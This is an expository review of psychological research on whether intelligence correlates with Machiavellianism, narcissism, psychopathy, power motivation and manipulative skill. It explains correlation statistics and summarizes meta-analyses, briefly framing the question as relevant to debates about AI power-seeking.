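# What human psychology finds about intelligence, dominance motivation and Machiavellianism

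## Terms, measures and how to read a correlation

For about a century, psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to personality. Some of that work bears on whether more intelligent people want power more than others do, or manipulate others more. The same question comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people expect highly capable AI systems to seek power. Others reply that intelligence has nothing to do with a wish to dominate, and cite humans as evidence. Whether the human evidence supports that claim depends mostly on correlations between mental tests and personality questionnaires.

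Edward Thorndike, an American pioneer of mental testing, wrote that "intelligence in general is correlated with virtue and goodwill toward men". Ackerman (2018) quotes this remark in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* and notes that Thorndike offered no figures for it. In 1940, Irving Lorge collected roughly 200 correlations between intelligence and personality scales, which ranged from −.49 to +.79, with a median of +.04. Later and better reviews also found mostly small correlations, so interpreting the findings depends heavily on what the tests measure and what a small correlation means.

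### Intelligence and its tests

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. General intelligence is what those scores have in common; researchers also call it general mental ability, GMA or *g*. Ackerman describes a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as spatial ability and perceptual speed below it, and narrow skills such as reading speed below those.

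Fluid ability, one of the broad abilities, is the ability to reason about new problems. Testers measure it with abstract puzzles, unfamiliar problems and tasks that rely on short-term memory. Crystallized ability is acquired knowledge, which they measure with vocabulary questions and tests of particular subjects. The two can relate differently to personality, because personality affects what people bother to learn. The psychologist Raymond Cattell suggested that someone who prefers books to company will probably develop a larger vocabulary. A negative correlation between sociability and vocabulary scores might therefore reflect years of reading more than reasoning ability.

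Intelligence tests measure how well people perform at their best, under a time limit and with right and wrong answers, while personality questionnaires ask how they usually behave. Ackerman gives this difference as one reason correlations between the two tend to be small. For the same reason, a questionnaire about manipulation measures how willing people say they are to manipulate others. Measuring their skill at it requires a separate test.

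### Machiavellianism and the dark triad

Machiavellianism is a personality trait marked by cynicism, readiness to manipulate others and weak moral commitment. The usual measure is Mach-IV, a questionnaire that the psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970 and based loosely on Machiavelli's writings. Respondents mark how far they agree with each of its 20 statements. Two of the statements are "It is wise to flatter important people" and "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there" (reprinted in Miller, Nicols and Konopaske, 2019, *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items*).

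Totals run from 20 to 140 on the common seven-point answer scale. Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013), in *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, found an average of about 72 among 107 French volunteers. They divide the statements into nine about deceiving people, nine about cynicism towards human nature and two about morality. So a person can score fairly high by thinking badly of humanity while rarely deceiving anyone.

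Mach-IV has other weaknesses. Some of its language is dated (one statement refers to a saying about P. T. Barnum, the nineteenth-century showman), and Miller and colleagues report that researchers have found anywhere from three to nine clusters among the answers. It is still the most widely used scale.

Psychologists often study Machiavellianism together with narcissism and psychopathy, and call the three the dark triad. Narcissism in this research usually means the grandiose form, a sense of superiority and entitlement. Psychopathy combines callousness with recklessness and a lack of remorse. All three traits vary by degree in the general population. The people who fill in the questionnaires are mostly students and ordinary adults, and few are patients or prisoners.

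The Short Dark Triad (SD3) measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with nine statements each. *Modified order of the SD3 items*, a version that labels each statement with its trait, lists "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" under Machiavellianism, "People see me as a natural leader" under narcissism and "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" under psychopathy. In theory, Machiavellians plan ahead while psychopaths act on impulse, but the older questionnaires separate the two rather poorly.

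### Wanting power, having it and exploiting people

In ordinary speech, people often confuse five things. A dominant manner is behavior such as speaking up, giving instructions and taking charge. Dominance as a trait is the stable tendency to behave like that. A wish for power, or power motive, is a desire to influence or control other people, whether or not one succeeds. Holding power depends on someone's position, such as whether they control the budget or can dismiss people. Willingness to exploit is a readiness to gain at other people's expense.

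A person can easily have one of these without the others. A head nurse may run a ward briskly and not want a higher post. A shy official may dream of running the ministry. An heir can control a company without ever having wanted it. A swindler may care about money and have no interest in being in charge.

Researchers do not all define these terms the same way. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) use "dominance" to mean influence through coercion, "power" to mean control of resources, and "status" to mean respect that others give freely. Their two studies show how far wanting status can diverge from having it. In the first, 281 adults in the United States completed Mach-IV and answered questions about how much they wanted respect and how much they felt they had. High scorers on Mach-IV wanted more respect than low scorers did but felt they had less.

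The second study, of 310 adults, used a newer Machiavellianism questionnaire, part of which measures confidence ("People look to me to get the job done"). High scorers again wanted respect more than low scorers did, but this time they also felt they had more of it. The change of questionnaire is the most obvious explanation, because agreeing that others look to you to get the job done is close to saying that they respect you. Differences between the samples may also have contributed.

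Another scale, the Machiavellian Personality Scale, explicitly combines several traits. *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* describes its separate parts for amoral manipulation, desire for control, desire for status and distrust of others. One statement about status is "I want to be rich and powerful someday". If brighter people scored a little higher on the total, the reason could be ambition alone, without any greater willingness to sabotage a colleague. Only the scores on the separate parts would show whether that was the case.

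### Reading a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together along a straight line. At zero, a person's score on one measure doesn't help in making a straight-line prediction of their score on the other. Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that the common habit of squaring *r* to get a "percentage of variance explained" is misleading.

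In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's result correlates .45 with the payoff and the dime's .89, about twice as much, which matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80% of the variance, which makes the dime look four times as important as the nickel.

There are two more useful translations. The first asks how often people in the top half on one trait are also in the top half on the other. If both traits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that a person is above the middle on both is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π), with the arcsine in radians. Statisticians call this Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier, according to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010). Half of all people are above the middle on the first trait, so among them the chance is twice as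 large:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

At *r* = .10 this gives about 53%, against 50% for two unrelated traits.

The second translation uses standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a score lies from the average. On most IQ scales one standard deviation is 15 points, so a person two standard deviations above average has an IQ of 130, and about one person in 44 scores higher. That person's expected distance from the average on the other trait is two standard deviations multiplied by *r*. If *r* = .10, the person is expected to be 0.2 standard deviations above average, higher than about 58% of people. At that correlation, individual scores vary around the expected value almost as widely as scores vary in the whole population.

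| Correlation | Chance of being in the top half on the second trait, for someone in the top half on the first | Expected position on the second trait, for someone 2 standard deviations up on the first | Funder and Ozer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 52% | +0.1 | very small |
| .10 | 53% | +0.2 | small |
| .20 | 56% | +0.4 | medium |
| .30 | 60% | +0.6 | large |
| .40 | 63% | +0.8 | very large, and probably an overestimate |

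A popular display presents *r* = .10 as 55 successes per hundred in one group and 45 in the other. This is correct when each variable has only two values, such as drug or no drug. Intelligence and Machiavellianism vary by degree, so the corresponding figure for them is 53% rather than 55%.

The labels in the table are based on comparisons with other findings. Funder and Ozer cite a survey of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology, which averaged .19, with a quarter at .11 or below. Outside psychology, they report correlations of .11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, and .44 between height and weight in American adults. A correlation of .10 is a poor guide to any one person, but it can still matter over many people or repeated encounters, because slight tendencies add up.

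An *r* near zero doesn't rule out a relation, because *r* measures only straight-line relations. Ackerman points out that extreme dominance and extreme submissiveness are both undesirable. If intelligent people clustered in the middle, intelligence and dominance would be related, but *r* could still be zero. No correlation shows by itself which trait influences the other, or whether something else influences both.

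### Correcting for unreliable measures

Test scores contain noise. People misread a question, guess luckily or answer in a bad mood. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, so a test with no noise would have a reliability of 1. Noise pulls correlations toward zero, and researchers often try to undo this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

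$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

If an intelligence test with a reliability of .90 has an observed correlation of .09 with a questionnaire with a reliability of .75, the product of the two reliabilities is .675, and its square root is about .82. Dividing .09 by .82 gives a corrected correlation of .11.

The correction is larger when the questionnaire is less reliable. Al Aïn and colleagues found a reliability of only .51 for the deceit statements in Mach-IV, and correcting the same .09 with that figure instead of .75 would give .13. The raw correlation is appropriate for predicting questionnaire scores from test scores. The corrected correlation estimates how the underlying traits relate, provided that the reliabilities are accurate.

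Morris (2023) explains in *Meta-Analysis in Organizational Research* that the adjustment usually increases both the correlation and the uncertainty around it. If the observed .09 had a margin of .05 to .13, the corrected .11 would have a margin of about .06 to .16. The formula also can't fix a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, such as one that counts cynicism as deceit. Range restriction, which occurs when a sample covers only part of the population's spread on a trait, usually shrinks correlations too and requires a separate adjustment.

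### Averages over many studies

A single study of a few hundred people can miss a correlation of .10 or exaggerate it badly. Meta-analysis estimates the average correlation across many studies, typically giving larger samples more weight. In *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), the largest such project on intelligence and personality, Stanek and Ones combined 60,690 correlations from more than two million people. They corrected for unreliability in both measures but could not correct for range restriction, because too few of the original studies reported the necessary data.

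Meta-analyses report two kinds of interval that look alike. A confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average correlation. A credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies between settings, once the researchers have allowed for chance differences between samples. Its limits are the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the true correlations. For an interval that covers the middle 80% of settings, the multiple is 1.28.

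Suppose a hundred studies of 200 people each give an average correlation of .10, and the true correlations have a standard deviation of .10 across settings. The 90% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .12, so the average is almost certainly positive. The 80% credibility interval runs from −.03 to .23, and in roughly one setting in six the true correlation is below zero. With four hundred studies, the confidence interval would narrow to about .09 to .11. The credibility interval would stay about the same because, as Botella and Sánchez-Meca (2024) explain in *Meta-analysis*, adding studies does not make the settings more alike. They recommend the prediction interval, which is similar but also allows for uncertainty in the estimates of the average and the spread.

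Stanek and Ones call a relation "generalizable" only if its credibility interval excludes zero. The invented example would fail that test, although its average is clearly positive.

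## Intelligence and the dark triad traits

Psychologists have made two opposite predictions about how intelligence relates to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, call them the "evil genius" and "compensatory" hypotheses.

### Two rival hypotheses

People who exploit others risk retaliation from their victims, less cooperation from colleagues and a bad reputation. The psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams, who coined the term dark triad in 2002, suggested that high intelligence may reduce these risks. Intelligent people might choose safer targets, tell more consistent lies and make better excuses. On this view, called the evil genius hypothesis, they can get away with exploiting others more often, so intelligence should correlate positively with all three traits.

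Some evolutionary psychologists think the dark traits may be adaptations to having trouble succeeding by approved means. For example, someone who can't win a promotion through skilled work may try flattery, bullying or fraud. If this compensatory hypothesis is right, intelligence should correlate negatively with the traits.

O'Boyle and colleagues list indirect evidence for and against a link between the dark traits and higher intelligence. People often find Machiavellians charming and astute at first, and narcissists' confidence helps them compete for leadership. On the other hand, people with a history of crime tend to score lower on intelligence tests and higher on the dark traits, and psychopathy is associated with impulsiveness and poor self-control. This evidence settles little, because charm isn't intelligence and offenders aren't typical of the population.

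Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, expected no relation. People who try complicated scheming aren't necessarily clever, even though it may well work better for clever people. Michels also notes that narcissism could correlate positively with intelligence because people whose intelligence brings them success may become conceited. That correlation would not show whether intelligence makes it easier to exploit others.

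Both hypotheses could be partly right. Perhaps some people exploit others because they are clever enough to get away with it, and some because they have no better option. The two groups would cancel out in a correlation. Michels looked for a curved relationship between intelligence and psychopathy in raw data from seven studies and found that a straight line fitted almost as well. There were too few comparable studies of Machiavellianism and narcissism to run the same check.

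### The average correlations

O'Boyle and colleagues collected 48 separate samples totaling 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. They left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children, because Paulhus and Williams had meant the dark triad to describe ordinary people. They also left out emotional intelligence. The average correlations between the three traits and general intelligence ranged from −.05 to .03, and none of them differed reliably from zero. At −.05, someone in the top half for intelligence has about a 48% chance of being in the top half on the trait.

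O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that sampling error may account for the clearly positive and clearly negative correlations in individual studies. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found more variation between studies than chance would produce. Some of this variation depended on who took part. Machiavellianism correlated +.079 with intelligence in student samples and −.043 in the others. The correlation also fell by about .01 for each additional year in a sample's average age.

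The student result is the closest these data come to linking higher intelligence with greater Machiavellianism, and the effect is tiny. Among students in the top half for intelligence, about 52.5% would be in the top half for Machiavellianism, compared with 48.6% among non-students in the top half for intelligence. Few samples contributed to the comparison, and universities select students partly for ability, which can distort a correlation.

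Michels later assembled a larger collection of 143 studies, most of them about psychopathy. These are the averages across all types of intelligence test:

| Trait | Correlations combined | People | Average correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 152 | 34,253 | −.075 | −.100 to −.050 |
| Machiavellianism | 15 | 1,901 | .024 | −.022 to .069 |
| Narcissism | 13 | 2,634 | .025 | −.013 to .063 |

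By these figures, a person with an IQ of 130 should score about 0.15 standard deviations below average on psychopathy, lower than about 56% of people. The same person should score 0.05 standard deviations above average on Machiavellianism and narcissism, higher than about 52% of people.

The average for psychopathy is fairly certain. The averages for narcissism and Machiavellianism are much less certain, since each comes from fewer than 3,000 people and Michels calculated them with a method whose results apply only to the included studies. Still, even the upper limit for Machiavellianism, .069, would rise only to about .08 after correcting for measurement error with reliabilities of .90 and .75. The data are compatible with a small positive correlation, but a large one is unlikely.

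Michels's results agree well with those of O'Boyle and colleagues. But Michels searched the earlier meta-analyses for studies, so some of the same samples probably appear in both, which would make the agreement less reassuring.

If intelligence and Machiavellianism are unrelated, about one person in 1,900 is still at least two standard deviations above average on both. A country with 60 million adults would have about 31,000 such people. The case histories of brilliant manipulators that have shaped the popular image of the psychopath since the 1940s are therefore compatible with a correlation of zero. There should be just as many equally Machiavellian people who are at least two standard deviations below average in intelligence, but their case histories are less interesting to read.

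### Narcissism and confidence

Narcissists have a high opinion of their own intelligence, but O'Boyle and colleagues cite research in which neither test scores nor other people's judgments supported it. The idea that narcissists are unusually bright may come partly from how they rate themselves.

In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, an appendix to their large meta-analytic project, Stanek and Ones (2023) report a corrected correlation of .03 between narcissism and general intelligence, from 15 samples with 8,609 people. For a separate trait, "grandiosity and intimidation", the correlation is −.11, from eight samples with 4,245 people. Its 80% credibility interval runs from −.26 to .05, so the negative relation does not meet their standard for a generalizable finding.

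*Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports a correlation of −.20 between IQ and narcissism among 701 people, which is much more negative than the meta-analytic averages. The correlation was −.24 for sadism, the enjoyment of hurting or humiliating others, and −.02 for Machiavellianism. The paper lists sadism as the third member of the dark triad, where most researchers have psychopathy. The margin of error is about .07 in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the narcissism result and the earlier averages. Something about the sample or the questionnaire probably produced it, but Erceg and colleagues say they don't know what.

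One possibility is that questionnaires differ in which side of narcissism they emphasize. Researchers distinguish narcissistic admiration (seeking praise through charm and display) from narcissistic rivalry (putting other people down). People who score high on one usually score high on the other. Hedrih (2023), in *Highly intelligent grandiose narcissists are less prone to narcissistic rivalry*, describes an Australian study in which this link weakened considerably among people with IQs above about 115 or 120. If that result holds up, a questionnaire that emphasizes rivalry should correlate more negatively with intelligence than one that emphasizes admiration. It would also mean that, contrary to the stereotype of the evil genius, intelligent narcissists are on average less unpleasant than other narcissists.

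Confidence may affect the test scores too. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites earlier work in which grandiose narcissism was associated with better performance on an arithmetic test and less stress. Most intelligence tests are timed, and staying calm helps people score higher. Differences in how nervous people were during the test could easily produce a correlation as small as .03.

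### The two sides of psychopathy

Psychopathy is the only one of the three traits with a well-supported correlation, and the details matter because psychopathy combines rather different things. Most of Michels's studies measured it with Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for prisoners. Researchers divide the content of the checklist into four parts:

- **Interpersonal:** superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation
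- **Affective:** callousness and lack of remorse or empathy
- **Lifestyle:** impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and a lack of long-term plans
- **Antisocial:** early behavior problems and crime

Researchers often combine the interpersonal and affective parts of psychopathy into one score and the lifestyle and antisocial parts into another. Michels found a small negative correlation between intelligence and the second score, which covers impulsive and criminal behavior, but no relation between intelligence and the interpersonal part, which includes manipulation.

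Michels's explanation is that people with criminal records tend to score lower on intelligence tests, as do impulsive and aggressive people. The checklist gives points for all of these. A man who has stolen cars since he was fourteen, never plans ahead and gets into fights will have a high score even if he lies badly. A smooth, calculating fraudster with no convictions gets few points for impulsiveness or criminal history. Lower intelligence among high scorers can therefore come entirely from people like the car thief.

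Psychopaths may also score lower on intelligence tests because they put less thought into them, a possibility that Christopher Kowalski, a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario, raised in an interview with the news site PsyPost. An impulsive person who guesses quickly to finish sooner will score below their ability.

Antisocial conduct is part of what the checklist defines as psychopathy, so, as Michels points out, crime should not be treated as a mere nuisance variable. The negative correlation concerns what clinicians and prison services care about. But the interpersonal part of the checklist is the most relevant to whether intelligent people manipulate others more.

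Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, looked at the parts of psychopathy separately. They objected to the exclusion of prisoners, patients and children from the earlier meta-analysis, since psychologists had studied psychopathy in those groups long before anyone spoke of a dark triad. They included those groups, along with studies of related diagnoses, for a total of 94 studies and 46,784 people. Their average correlation between intelligence and overall psychopathy was −.07, practically the same as Michels's. Intelligence correlated −.09 with the impulsive, criminal side of psychopathy and .01 with the manipulative, callous side.

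The four parts look like this, with asterisks for correlations that differ reliably from zero:

| Part of psychopathy | Overall IQ | Verbal ability | Nonverbal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | .14* | −.03 | .05 |
| Affective | −.16* | −.18* | −.12* |
| Lifestyle | −.05 | −.19* | −.17* |
| Antisocial | −.12 | −.18* | −.20* |

The interpersonal correlation of .14 is the strongest support here for the evil genius hypothesis, but there is good reason to distrust it. It barely reached statistical significance, and it rests on a handful of correlations that differ widely. IQ tests combine verbal and nonverbal scores, so a real correlation of .14 with overall IQ should appear in at least one of them, but the correlations with those scores are −.03 and .05. They probably don't match because the figures in each column come from different studies. Michels, who applied stricter rules about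 which comparisons to include, found no correlation for the interpersonal part. The lifestyle row has a similar inconsistency in the other direction.

Callousness correlates more consistently with intelligence. The correlation is negative in all three columns, so more intelligent people in these studies were, on average, slightly less callous. This counts against the evil genius hypothesis, which predicts that intelligent people would feel less need for remorse because they can hurt others with fewer consequences for themselves.

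Some questionnaires also count boldness, meaning social confidence and emotional stability, as part of psychopathy. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of .15 between boldness and overall IQ. Critics doubt that boldness belongs in a measure of psychopathy, since a calm and confident person need not exploit anyone. The researchers placed boldness on the manipulative, callous side when they combined questionnaires. Without it, that side's average correlation with IQ, which was .01, would probably have been a little below zero.

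Results for psychiatric diagnoses based mainly on behavior fit Michels's explanation. Intelligence correlated at −.13 with antisocial personality disorder, which requires a persistent disregard for other people's rights, and at −.11 with conduct disorder, its counterpart in children and adolescents.

This pattern gives some support to one form of the compensatory hypothesis, that people with poor prospects at school and work may be more likely to turn to crime. The data don't show that they turn to charm and manipulation. If they did, Machiavellianism and the interpersonal part of psychopathy should also correlate negatively with intelligence.

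For all of these averages, the results of individual studies vary widely. In the studies that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined for overall psychopathy, chance could not explain about 83% of the variation between correlations. They tested ten characteristics of the studies, including age, sex and type of test, but found no consistent explanation. Michels found much the same. So although −.07 describes the middle of the literature well, a new study could find a quite different correlation.

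### Machiavellianism and fluid ability

The main challenge to the near-zero average correlations between Machiavellianism and intelligence concerns fluid ability, the ability to reason about new problems. Kowalski and colleagues argued that scheming should depend on this ability, but that earlier studies had mostly tested acquired knowledge. In *The Dark Triad traits and intelligence* (2018), they tested 128 Polish high school students and found that those with higher fluid ability tended to be more Machiavellian. Narcissism and psychopathy had no significant relation to fluid ability.

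The argument is reasonable, since planning a deception several moves ahead seems closer to solving a puzzle than to knowing vocabulary, but the study is weak evidence for it. With 128 people, a correlation must reach about .17 to be statistically significant, so significant results from a sample this small tend to exaggerate the true size. The students also had above-average IQs. Kowalski told PsyPost that more research should come before any sweeping conclusions.

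Stanek and Ones provide a broader test. Their appendix gives separate corrected correlations for general intelligence, fluid ability and induction, the part of fluid ability used to find the rule behind a pattern. It also covers a "non-manipulative" trait, on which a high score means a person manipulates others less. Each cell shows the corrected correlation, then the numbers of samples and people.

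| Trait | General intelligence | Fluid ability | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .01 (17 samples; 3,247) | .20 (3 samples; 1,070) | .13 (4 samples; 72,153) |
| Non-manipulative | −.02 (46 samples; 14,658) | .09 (53 samples; 71,738) | .08 (132 samples; 123,436) |

A true correlation of .20 would be worth taking seriously. Someone two standard deviations above average in fluid ability would be expected to be more Machiavellian than about 66% of people, compared with about 60% if the correlation were .13. But three samples with 1,070 people can't establish that the true correlation is .20, because one unusual sample could account for most of the observed correlation.

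The average of .13 for induction appears much stronger, with more than 72,000 people and a confidence interval of .13 to .14, but it may be essentially the result of a single study with one reasoning test and one questionnaire. Other traits in the same table have similar totals. Politeness has 73,945 people in 11 samples, curiosity has 73,707 in nine and stress tolerance has 72,891 in eight. Totals that close together suggest that one large data set supplied roughly 70,000 people for each trait.

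That would also explain the consistency. The credibility interval for Machiavellianism and induction begins and ends at .13, as if the correlation never varied between settings. When one sample carries almost all the weight, the other three can hardly change the average or the spread. The narrow confidence interval also applies mainly to the people in that sample and the questionnaire they answered.

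The corrected correlation between politeness and induction is −.12, which gives the exception some support. People who reason well may be somewhat less polite as well as somewhat more Machiavellian. But if the same 70,000 people completed both scales, this is hardly independent evidence.

The results for the non-manipulative scale are a harder problem for the evil genius hypothesis. The scale correlates positively with fluid ability and induction, so better reasoners described themselves as slightly less manipulative. These correlations come from many more samples than the ones for Machiavellianism. They vary across samples (the credibility interval for induction runs from −.02 to .17), so by Stanek and Ones's standard this relation isn't generalizable either. Still, most of that interval is positive, and the hypothesis requires a negative correlation.

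The correlation of .13 with Machiavellianism seems more likely to come from a peculiarity of the few questionnaires involved than from intelligent people agreeing more with statements about cynicism or ambition. In the same appendix, Stanek and Ones report a corrected correlation of .15 between induction and trust in other people, and −.03 between induction and ambition. Better reasoners were less manipulative, more trusting and no more ambitious, so it is hard to see which part of Machiavellianism would produce a positive correlation.

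There is also an arithmetical difficulty. Suppose a general intelligence test gives equal weight to reasoning and acquired knowledge, and the two correlate .6 with each other. The correlation of Machiavellianism with the whole test is then

$$r_{\text{whole}} = \frac{r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{knowledge}}}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times .6}}$$

If Machiavellianism correlates .20 with reasoning but only .01 with the whole test, its correlation with knowledge must be about −.18, so more Machiavellian people would have to score lower on knowledge. Michels compared verbal and nonverbal tests, a rough version of the same distinction, and found no meaningful difference between them. The comparison included few studies of Machiavellianism, so it doesn't rule this pattern out, but those studies show no evidence of it.

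Later researchers have been less cautious about the exception. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites Stanek and Ones's result as evidence of a link between Machiavellianism and fluid ability, without mentioning how few samples produced it. Erceg and colleagues' 2024 data show no sign of a link, with a correlation of −.02 between Machiavellianism and overall IQ. Using overall IQ would weaken a correlation specific to reasoning, but a strong one should still have been partly visible.

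A true correlation of up to about .10 between Machiavellianism and fluid ability remains quite possible, but one of .20 is improbable. Researchers would need about 780 people, six times as many as Kowalski and colleagues tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of .10. The sample should consist of adults of all educational levels, and the questionnaire should give separate scores for manipulation, cynicism and ambition.

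## Whether Machiavellian people read and manipulate others better

Someone can agree that it is wise to flatter important people without being good at flattery. The near-zero correlation between Machiavellianism and general intelligence doesn't show how well high scorers on Mach-IV read and manipulate others, because the skill may depend on abilities that IQ tests barely measure, such as noticing that a buyer is nervous or guessing what a colleague would like to hear.

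### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognize emotions in oneself and others, manage them and use them in making decisions. Psychologists measure it in two ways. Ability tests use problems with right and wrong answers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face, while self-report questionnaires ask people how well they handle emotions. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, cite weak corrected correlations of .12 to .23 between the two measures, so many people who consider themselves perceptive do poorly on the tests.

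Miao and colleagues combined 38 studies of emotional intelligence and the dark triad. Across both kinds of measure, the corrected correlation was −.29 for Machiavellianism, −.17 for psychopathy and .02 for narcissism. Ability tests measure skill better, and on those alone the correlation for Machiavellianism was −.31. A person two standard deviations above average on Machiavellianism should therefore score about 0.6 standard deviations below average on such a test, lower than about 73% of people. Still, about 40% of people in the top half for Machiavellianism are also in the top half for tested emotional intelligence, so many people are both willing to manipulate others and at least average in skill.

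Some of these tests count an answer as correct if most people, or a panel of experts, chose it. Cynics who see calculation behind a friendly smile lose points even when they are right. This could explain part of the negative correlation, but probably not all of it.

The correlation for psychopathy depends heavily on the measure. It was −.43 with the Dirty Dozen, a twelve-statement questionnaire that covers all three dark traits, and −.03 with Hare's checklist, which trained interviewers fill in. Miao and colleagues point out that Dirty Dozen scores are associated with callousness, which overlaps with a lack of empathy almost by definition. The results for Machiavellianism varied less, from −.22 with the Dirty Dozen to −.37 with Mach-IV. A check for unpublished studies changed the average correlation for Machiavellianism by less than a fifth. For psychopathy and narcissism, it suggested the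 true correlations may be somewhat more negative than the published ones.

### Cognitive empathy

Psychologists distinguish between understanding what another person thinks or feels (cognitive empathy) and sharing the feeling (affective empathy). A swindler needs to understand his victims but may do better if he doesn't share their feelings. Many researchers have suspected that Machiavellian people have good cognitive empathy but little affective empathy.

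*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of 5,328 people in total. The studies measured empathy only with self-report questionnaires. The table shows its averages for cognitive empathy beside the results for emotional intelligence.

| Trait | Emotional intelligence, ability tests | Emotional intelligence, self-report | Cognitive empathy, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
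| Machiavellianism | −.31 | −.27 | −.089 |
| Psychopathy | −.21 | −.16 | −.229 |
| Narcissism | −.10 | .05 | .061 |

Miao and colleagues corrected for unreliable measures, while Shukla and Upadhyay did not, but a correction would only change −.089 to about −.11. The correlations with affective empathy were −.291 for Machiavellianism, −.347 for psychopathy and −.134 for narcissism. So Machiavellian people report a bigger shortfall in sharing others' feelings than in understanding them. They don't report understanding others better than average, which they would have to do to fit the image of the cold but perceptive manipulator.

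Some of these averages are less reliable than they look. Shukla and Upadhyay describe all the results for Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy as negative, but their list includes a correlation of +.13 among 263 Serbian students. The average of −.089 is right only if that result counts as positive, so the mistake seems to be in the description. They expect the true correlation in a new study to fall between −.24 and .06. For psychopathy, a single study of 733 people reported −.57, while a simple average of the other ten is about −.18.

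Questionnaires are also a poor way to measure this skill. Shukla and Upadhyay note that earlier research suggests self-reported empathy reflects how much people want to empathize more than how well they do it. Al Aïn and colleagues gave their 107 French volunteers both an empathy questionnaire and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. In the test, people look at 36 photographs of the area around the eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Mach-IV scores correlated −.25 with the test and −.37 with self-rated cognitive empathy, but the test and the self-ratings correlated only .18 with each other.

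The separate parts of Mach-IV are more informative. Scores on the cynicism statements correlated −.30 with the Eyes test. Scores on the deceit statements correlated −.12, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Cynical people may therefore misread faces more often, while people willing to deceive may read them about as well as anyone else. But the deceit scores are noisy, which could hide a moderate relation.

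Other tests of mind reading give mixed results. Al Aïn and colleagues cite two teams that used stories in which the listener must keep track of who knows what. One found no correlation between performance and Machiavellianism, and the other found a negative one. *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls* reports that recent meta-analyses found mostly negative correlations between emotion recognition and both Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and none or weakly positive ones for narcissism.

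If Machiavellian people don't read others especially well, they may manipulate by means that require little insight. In *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a review of 23 studies, Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues (2023) suggest seduction and intimidation as examples. A threat works on most people even when the person making it knows little about their feelings. The reviewers think that, of the three dark triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), narcissism is the most likely to go with understanding others and using that understanding, but they doubt how far narcissists' flattering descriptions of themselves can be trusted.

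### Bargaining games

In the mid-1950s, Richard Christie and two political scientists listed four characteristics of a successful manipulator: little emotional involvement with other people, little concern for conventional morality, no serious mental disorder and little commitment to an ideology. This original list did not include special insight into others. They first checked it by interviewing junior fellows at a research center about the senior scientists who had trained them. *Machiavellianism and Power-Dependence Relations in Same and Mixed-Sex Triads* (Benedict, 1972) reports that the fellows' descriptions largely fitted the list.

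Christie and Florence Geis later tested the idea with games, which they reported in *Studies in Machiavellianism*. In the Ten Dollar Game, three players sat at a table with ten one-dollar bills on it. Any two of them could take the money if they agreed how to split it, and the third got nothing. The third player could keep offering one of them a better deal, and the game ended when two players had an agreement the third couldn't break.

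In all seven groups that played, the player with the highest Machiavellianism score was one of the final pair. Two of every three players end up in the pair, so the highest scorer would be included all seven times by luck alone with a probability of (2/3)⁷, or about .059. This is slightly above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

In the Con Game, players competed for points over a series of games and could form alliances, haggle over shares and betray a partner at a good moment. Among male undergraduates, Machiavellianism correlated .71 with success. Players high in Machiavellianism did particularly well when the bargaining situation was ambiguous.

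A correlation of .71 is almost certainly too high. The reliability of Mach-V, a version of the questionnaire in which people choose between statements, was only in the .60s. At a reliability of .65, an observed correlation of .71 would imply a corrected one of about .88, even before correcting for luck in the game. Christie and Geis also used Mach-IV to select players, which would have reduced measurement error, but personality questionnaires rarely predict behavior anywhere near this well.

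Benedict tried to extend the finding to women and mixed groups at City College in New York. Each group had one player with a high Mach-V score and two with low scores. They bargained over 100 points in each of ten rounds, using numbered tiles that made some players stronger than others. Across 24 groups, high scorers did no better than low scorers.

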